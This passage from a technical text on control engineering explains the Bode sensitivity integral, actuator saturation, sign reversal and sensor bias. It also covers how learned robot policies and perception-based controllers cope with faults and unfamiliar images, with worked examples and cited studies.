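The sum is over the unstable poles $p_i$ of the plant and controller. A pole at 5, for example, makes a deviation grow as $e^{5t}$ without feedback. The formula holds for any linear loop that is stable when closed and whose gain falls faster than $1/\omega$ at high frequencies. With no unstable poles, the sum is zero, so feedback that shrinks errors at some frequencies must enlarge them at others.

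Suppose a designer wants to cut errors tenfold at frequencies up to 10 radians per second. This contributes $10\ln 0.1$, or about −23, so the remaining frequencies must contribute +23. An unstable pole at 5 raises that requirement by $5\pi$, or about 15.7. The table shows the average factor by which errors then grow between 10 radians per second and the highest frequency at which the loop can still act as designed.

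| Highest usable frequency (rad/s) | No unstable pole | Unstable pole at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 48 |
| 50 | 1.78 | 2.63 |
| 100 | 1.29 | 1.54 |
| 200 | 1.13 | 1.23 |

In practice, the designer cannot make the increase negligible by spreading it thinly over an infinite range of frequencies. Stein (2003), in the printed version of the lecture *Respect the Unstable*, explains that the loop would have to follow its design precisely at very high frequencies, where real machines flex, computers sample too slowly and actuators lag. Stein calls the usable range the available bandwidth.

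Balancing a stick on one's hand shows the effect. A stick of length $\ell$ with its mass at the top has an unstable pole at $\sqrt{g/\ell}$, and Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at about 2 cycles per second. Even if the person spreads the sensitivity evenly over that range, errors grow by a factor of at least 2.2 with a 1-metre stick and about 12 with a 10-centimetre one.

Stein applied the same calculation to the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. With an unstable pole at 6 and an available bandwidth of 40 radians per second, the peak in $S$ could not be much below 1.75. Several design teams had argued over who was at fault for the poor stability margins before they agreed that the limit was real.

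Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, rechecked these figures with detailed models of the aircraft. The value of 40 was reasonable, but Stein had attributed it to the airframe and the computer. Grauer traces it mainly to the actuators and the control law, which had raised the available bandwidth from about 25. For the newer X-59, estimating bandwidth from the hardware alone gave overly optimistic results. Grauer considers the calculation useful for understanding the trade-off but too imprecise for design.

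The integral also constrains a learned feedback law that behaves linearly for small deviations, but not learned feedforward, which acts on the reference and leaves $S$ unchanged. Feedforward from an accurate inverse model can therefore improve tracking at frequencies where feedback makes it worse. For unexpected disturbances, the remedies are faster actuators and sensors, or a less unstable plant. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole.

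### Motors at their limit

The backup-controller example used an unstable plant with a limited command. Its general form is

$$\dot x = ax + u, \qquad |u| \le 1 .$$

No controller can bring the state back once it exceeds $1/a$, which is 0.5 for $a = 2$. A lasting model error of 0.4 in the same direction uses up 40% of the command and lowers this limit to 0.3.

Actuators also take time to move. If the command starts at zero and can change by at most 1 per second, the limit falls from 0.5 to about 0.22, even without a model error. In Stein's simulation of the X-29, the aircraft overshot small commands but settled. Slightly larger commands drove the actuators to their maximum speed, and the aircraft diverged. Similar oscillations, with saturated actuators, caused a Gripen fighter prototype to crash in 1989. Engineers redesigned its control laws, but a second Gripen accident happened in 1993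 for similar reasons.

Stein gives the Chernobyl reactor as another example. Its operators had withdrawn almost all the control rods, and the reactor was unstable at low power. When the power began to rise, the control system inserted the available rods at full speed, but their effect was too small and too slow to stop the rise.

A stable plant stays bounded when its motor saturates, but it may never reach its target. With the 0.4 kg tool, the elbow needs 4.9 newton-metres to hold the forearm level. If the motor can supply only 4, the forearm can rest only at 35° or more above or below level. An integral term keeps adding up the error, so the arm overshoots when somebody removes the tool. Designers can prevent the overshoot by pausing the integral while the motor is at its limit, but the forearm will still sag. An unmatched disturbance is worse, because no command opposes it directly, however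 strong the motor is.

More powerful or faster actuators raise these limits. Otherwise, engineers can restrict the references to keep the plant well inside the recoverable region and leave some actuator command in reserve for model errors. Switching to a backup controller doesn't extend the region, because the backup uses the same actuators.

### Commands with a reversed effect

Feedback depends on a command pushing the system in the expected direction. In the plant $\dot x = bu$ with $u = -5x$, a deviation shrinks by a factor of about 150 in one second if $b = 1$. If $b = -1$, it grows by the same factor, whereas without feedback it would stay constant. Doubling the gain with $b = -1$ makes it grow by a factor of about 22,000. A motor wired backwards has this effect. The mirrored camera in the example from Wibowo and colleagues does too, because it reverses the measured error.

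The sign can also change during operation. Suppose a command $u$ produces an output

$$y = 2u - u^2 ,$$

which rises until $u = 1$ and then falls, much as a wing's lift rises with its angle until the wing stalls. An integral controller raises $u$ whenever $y$ is below its reference. With a reference of 0.8, it settles at $u = 0.55$. But if a temporary loss of output leads the controller to raise $u$ past 1.45, the output stays below 0.8 after the disturbance has gone. The controller then keeps raising $u$, which lowers the output further. A reference of 1.2 causes the same failure without any disturbance, because the plant can't produce an output above 1.

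Capping $u$ at 1 prevents both failures in this example if the designer knows where the peak is. If a change in the plant may have flipped its sign, a brief test command can reveal the sign before the loop takes over. Some adaptive controllers try both signs during operation, but the state can move a long way while they search. The compensators described earlier are designed for a known sign.

### A wrong sensor and no measured error

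A loop with an integral term drives its sensor's reading to the reference, so a sensor bias of $b$ leaves the plant off by $b$ while the measured error is zero. The elbow's slipped sensor reads 5° too high, which puts the tip of the forearm 4.4 centimetres from its target.

A compensator may detect a discrepancy but correct for the wrong cause. Suppose the sensor reads 45° while the forearm is at 40°. Gravity then exerts 0.17 newton-metres more than the model predicts, about as much as a 50-gram load at the tip would add. The compensator supplies this extra torque but leaves the angle wrong.

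*Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared two faults on real robot arms. In both, a joint commanded to angle $a$ moves to $a + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a constant offset. With a biased actuator, the sensor reads $a + \delta$, so an outer loop could measure the offset and subtract it from the next command. With a wrongly zeroed joint sensor, the reading is $a$, as in normal operation, so only the cameras can reveal the fault.

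The original policy succeeded in 88.8% of runs on four precise tasks, such as inserting a tube. With a biased actuator it succeeded in 7.5%, and with a wrongly zeroed sensor in 5.0%. The policy then learned to adapt using a summary of its own failed attempts, including the camera images. Its training data combined failed attempts recorded under known offsets with expert demonstrations corrected to match those offsets. With up to six attempts per run, the adapted policy recovered 80% to 84% of the lost performance. This method requires a task that the robot can safely fail and a scene that somebody can reset, and the tests covered only constant offsets.

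Additional sensors help if they don't share a fault. With two angle sensors, engineers can detect a disagreement but need a third to tell by majority which one is wrong. Stein notes that, in general, outvoting $f$ failed channels takes $2f+1$ channels. Identical channels can still share a design error, so some aircraft use different hardware and software in each. Voting also becomes difficult when small differences in the input produce large differences in the output, so there is reason to limit the slope of a learned controller in such a system.

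*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to learned policies. Each network in a group receives a different random subset of the sensor readings, and the group's command gives more weight to networks that are more certain. When an offset of 0.1 on one joint-angle reading stopped a simulated four-legged robot from walking, networks that did not use that reading were unaffected. Every network was then trained to match the group's combined command. Over 100 episodes, groups whose networks each received 50% or 70% of the readings recovered almost completely. A group whose networks all received every reading did not, and neither did any group without the further training. Faults in several sensors at once remain untested.

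The position of a sensor can matter as much as the number of sensors. *Learning Locomotion on Discrete Terrain via Minimal Proximity Sensing* (2026) compares two walking policies, one that uses distance sensors on the feet and one that looks up the ground height beneath each foot's calculated position. They performed equally well when the joint readings were correct. When the readings had a constant offset, the second policy's performance deteriorated much faster because it was looking up the wrong patch of ground.

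### Guarantees for control from images

A camera image contains no position that a conventional loop can use directly, so a network has to estimate it. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, prove when a loop around such a network keeps its errors small. They assume that the plant is linear and known. Let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between the plant's state and the matching training states, and $e$ the largest error in the network's estimate. Then

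$$e \le R_0 + S_e\Delta, \qquad \Delta \le D + \phi e .$$

$R_0$ is the estimation error at the training states, and $S_e$ is how fast that error can grow with distance from them. $D$ is the distance that would remain with perfect estimates, and $\phi$ is how strongly the controller turns estimation errors into motion. Combining the inequalities gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{D+\phi R_0}{1-\phi S_e},$$

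if $\phi S_e$ is below 1. With $D = 0.1$ metres, $R_0 = 0.05$ metres, $\phi = 2$ and $S_e = 0.2$, the plant stays within 0.33 metres of the training states. The slope $S_e$ must hold over at least that distance. If the engineers have checked it only up to 0.3 metres, they have no guarantee. If $S_e$ is 0.5, there is no bound at any distance.

This is the small-gain condition again, and the designer can satisfy it by choosing a controller with a smaller $\phi$, though this makes tracking somewhat worse. In tests with images from a driving simulator, ordinary controllers drifted away from the training data until the position estimates failed, while controllers designed with the condition stayed near the data. The tests provide little evidence about real car dynamics because the vehicle's motion followed a simple linear model.

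The theorem covers positions outside the training set, but it assumes that the image depends only on the plant's state, so the same position always produces the same picture. Dean, Matni and colleagues expect the results to extend to small changes such as pixel noise if the network's response to them is bounded. Nightfall or a dirty lens can change the picture at every position, including those in the training set, and $R_0$ then no longer describes the network's error.

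Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, present a safety filter that allows for estimation errors, and demonstrate it on a simulated Segway. For a robot approaching a wall, let $\hat x$ be the estimated distance and $\epsilon$ the largest error the filter allows for. The filter limits the speed of approach to $\gamma(\hat x - \epsilon)$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$ metres, the robot stops before it reaches the wall if the error stays within this bound. But if an unfamiliar image makes the estimate 0.5 metres too long, the filter still permits 0.15 metres per second when the robot is touching the wall.

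*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) replaces the fixed $\epsilon$ with one that grows with the network's uncertainty, measured for example by the disagreement among five separately trained networks. It multiplies the current uncertainty by the largest ratio of error to uncertainty in a calibration set. If the ratio is 2, an uncertainty of 0.1 gives a margin of 0.2 metres, and an uncertainty of 0.4 gives 0.8. The method needs neither correct labels for the new images nor a known limit on the shift, which earlier guarantees for unfamiliar images required. In simulations of a small racing car with a laser scanner and a four-legged robot with a camera, it kept both safe.

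Yun and Azizan offer no proof that the margin covers the error on unfamiliar images. The networks may agree on a wrong answer, and the calibration makes this harder to notice because it leaves out points with unusual uncertainty, including those where the network was confident but wrong and its uncertainty gave no warning. They remove these points to keep the margin from becoming too large. A sensor that measures distance in another way, or retraining on images from the new conditions, addresses the error itself.

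### Accurate tracking of a wrong target

When a policy sends targets to the feedback loops at a robot's joints, a wrong reading of an object's position produces a wrong target. The loops can then follow every command accurately while the gripper closes beside the object.

Training on noisy positions appears to protect against this, but Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, found that most of the protection disappears in use. In human demonstrations, the arm moves towards the object, so the arm's own position helps to predict where the object is. A policy trained with noise of standard deviation $s$ learns to combine this prediction with the reading, and gives the reading a weight of

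$$\alpha = \frac{V}{V+s^2},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the prediction's error. With a typical prediction error of 7 millimetres and noise of 12, the weight is 0.25. On recorded demonstrations, a reading that is 10 millimetres off therefore shifts the policy's estimate by only about 2.5.

In use, the policy steers the arm, so the arm's position depends on the policy's earlier estimates. If the arm moves to each new estimate before the next reading, each step closes a quarter of the remaining gap to the false position, and eight steps close 90% of the original gap. Before contact, a constant offset is indistinguishable from an object that has moved.

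Malili tested this in simulation, on two tasks in the robomimic benchmark. All 15 policies suitable for the comparison reacted more strongly to a constant offset when running the task than on the recorded data, and eight followed it almost completely. Training with noise also made one type of policy less reliable when its readings were perfect. It picked up and placed a can in every run if trained without noise, but in only 22% of runs if trained with noise of 24 millimetres. The experiments do not show whether the lower weight on the reading caused these failures.

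Changes in the scene can mislead a policy even when the arm works normally. *What Does a Skill Vocabulary Cost?* (2026) reports that a policy's success rate fell from 85.8% to 36.6% under changes in viewpoint, starting state, sensor noise, layout, texture and lighting. None of these changes affects the motors or the weight of the arm, so stiffer joint loops or a better compensator would have had little to correct.

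Engineers can add checks that reject targets outside the workspace or too far from the previous one, but these checks still accept a plausible target beside the wrong cup. Retraining the policy on the new conditions can improve its targets. A touch sensor in the gripper can provide independent evidence of contact, but this helps only if the policy has learned what to do when the object isn't there.
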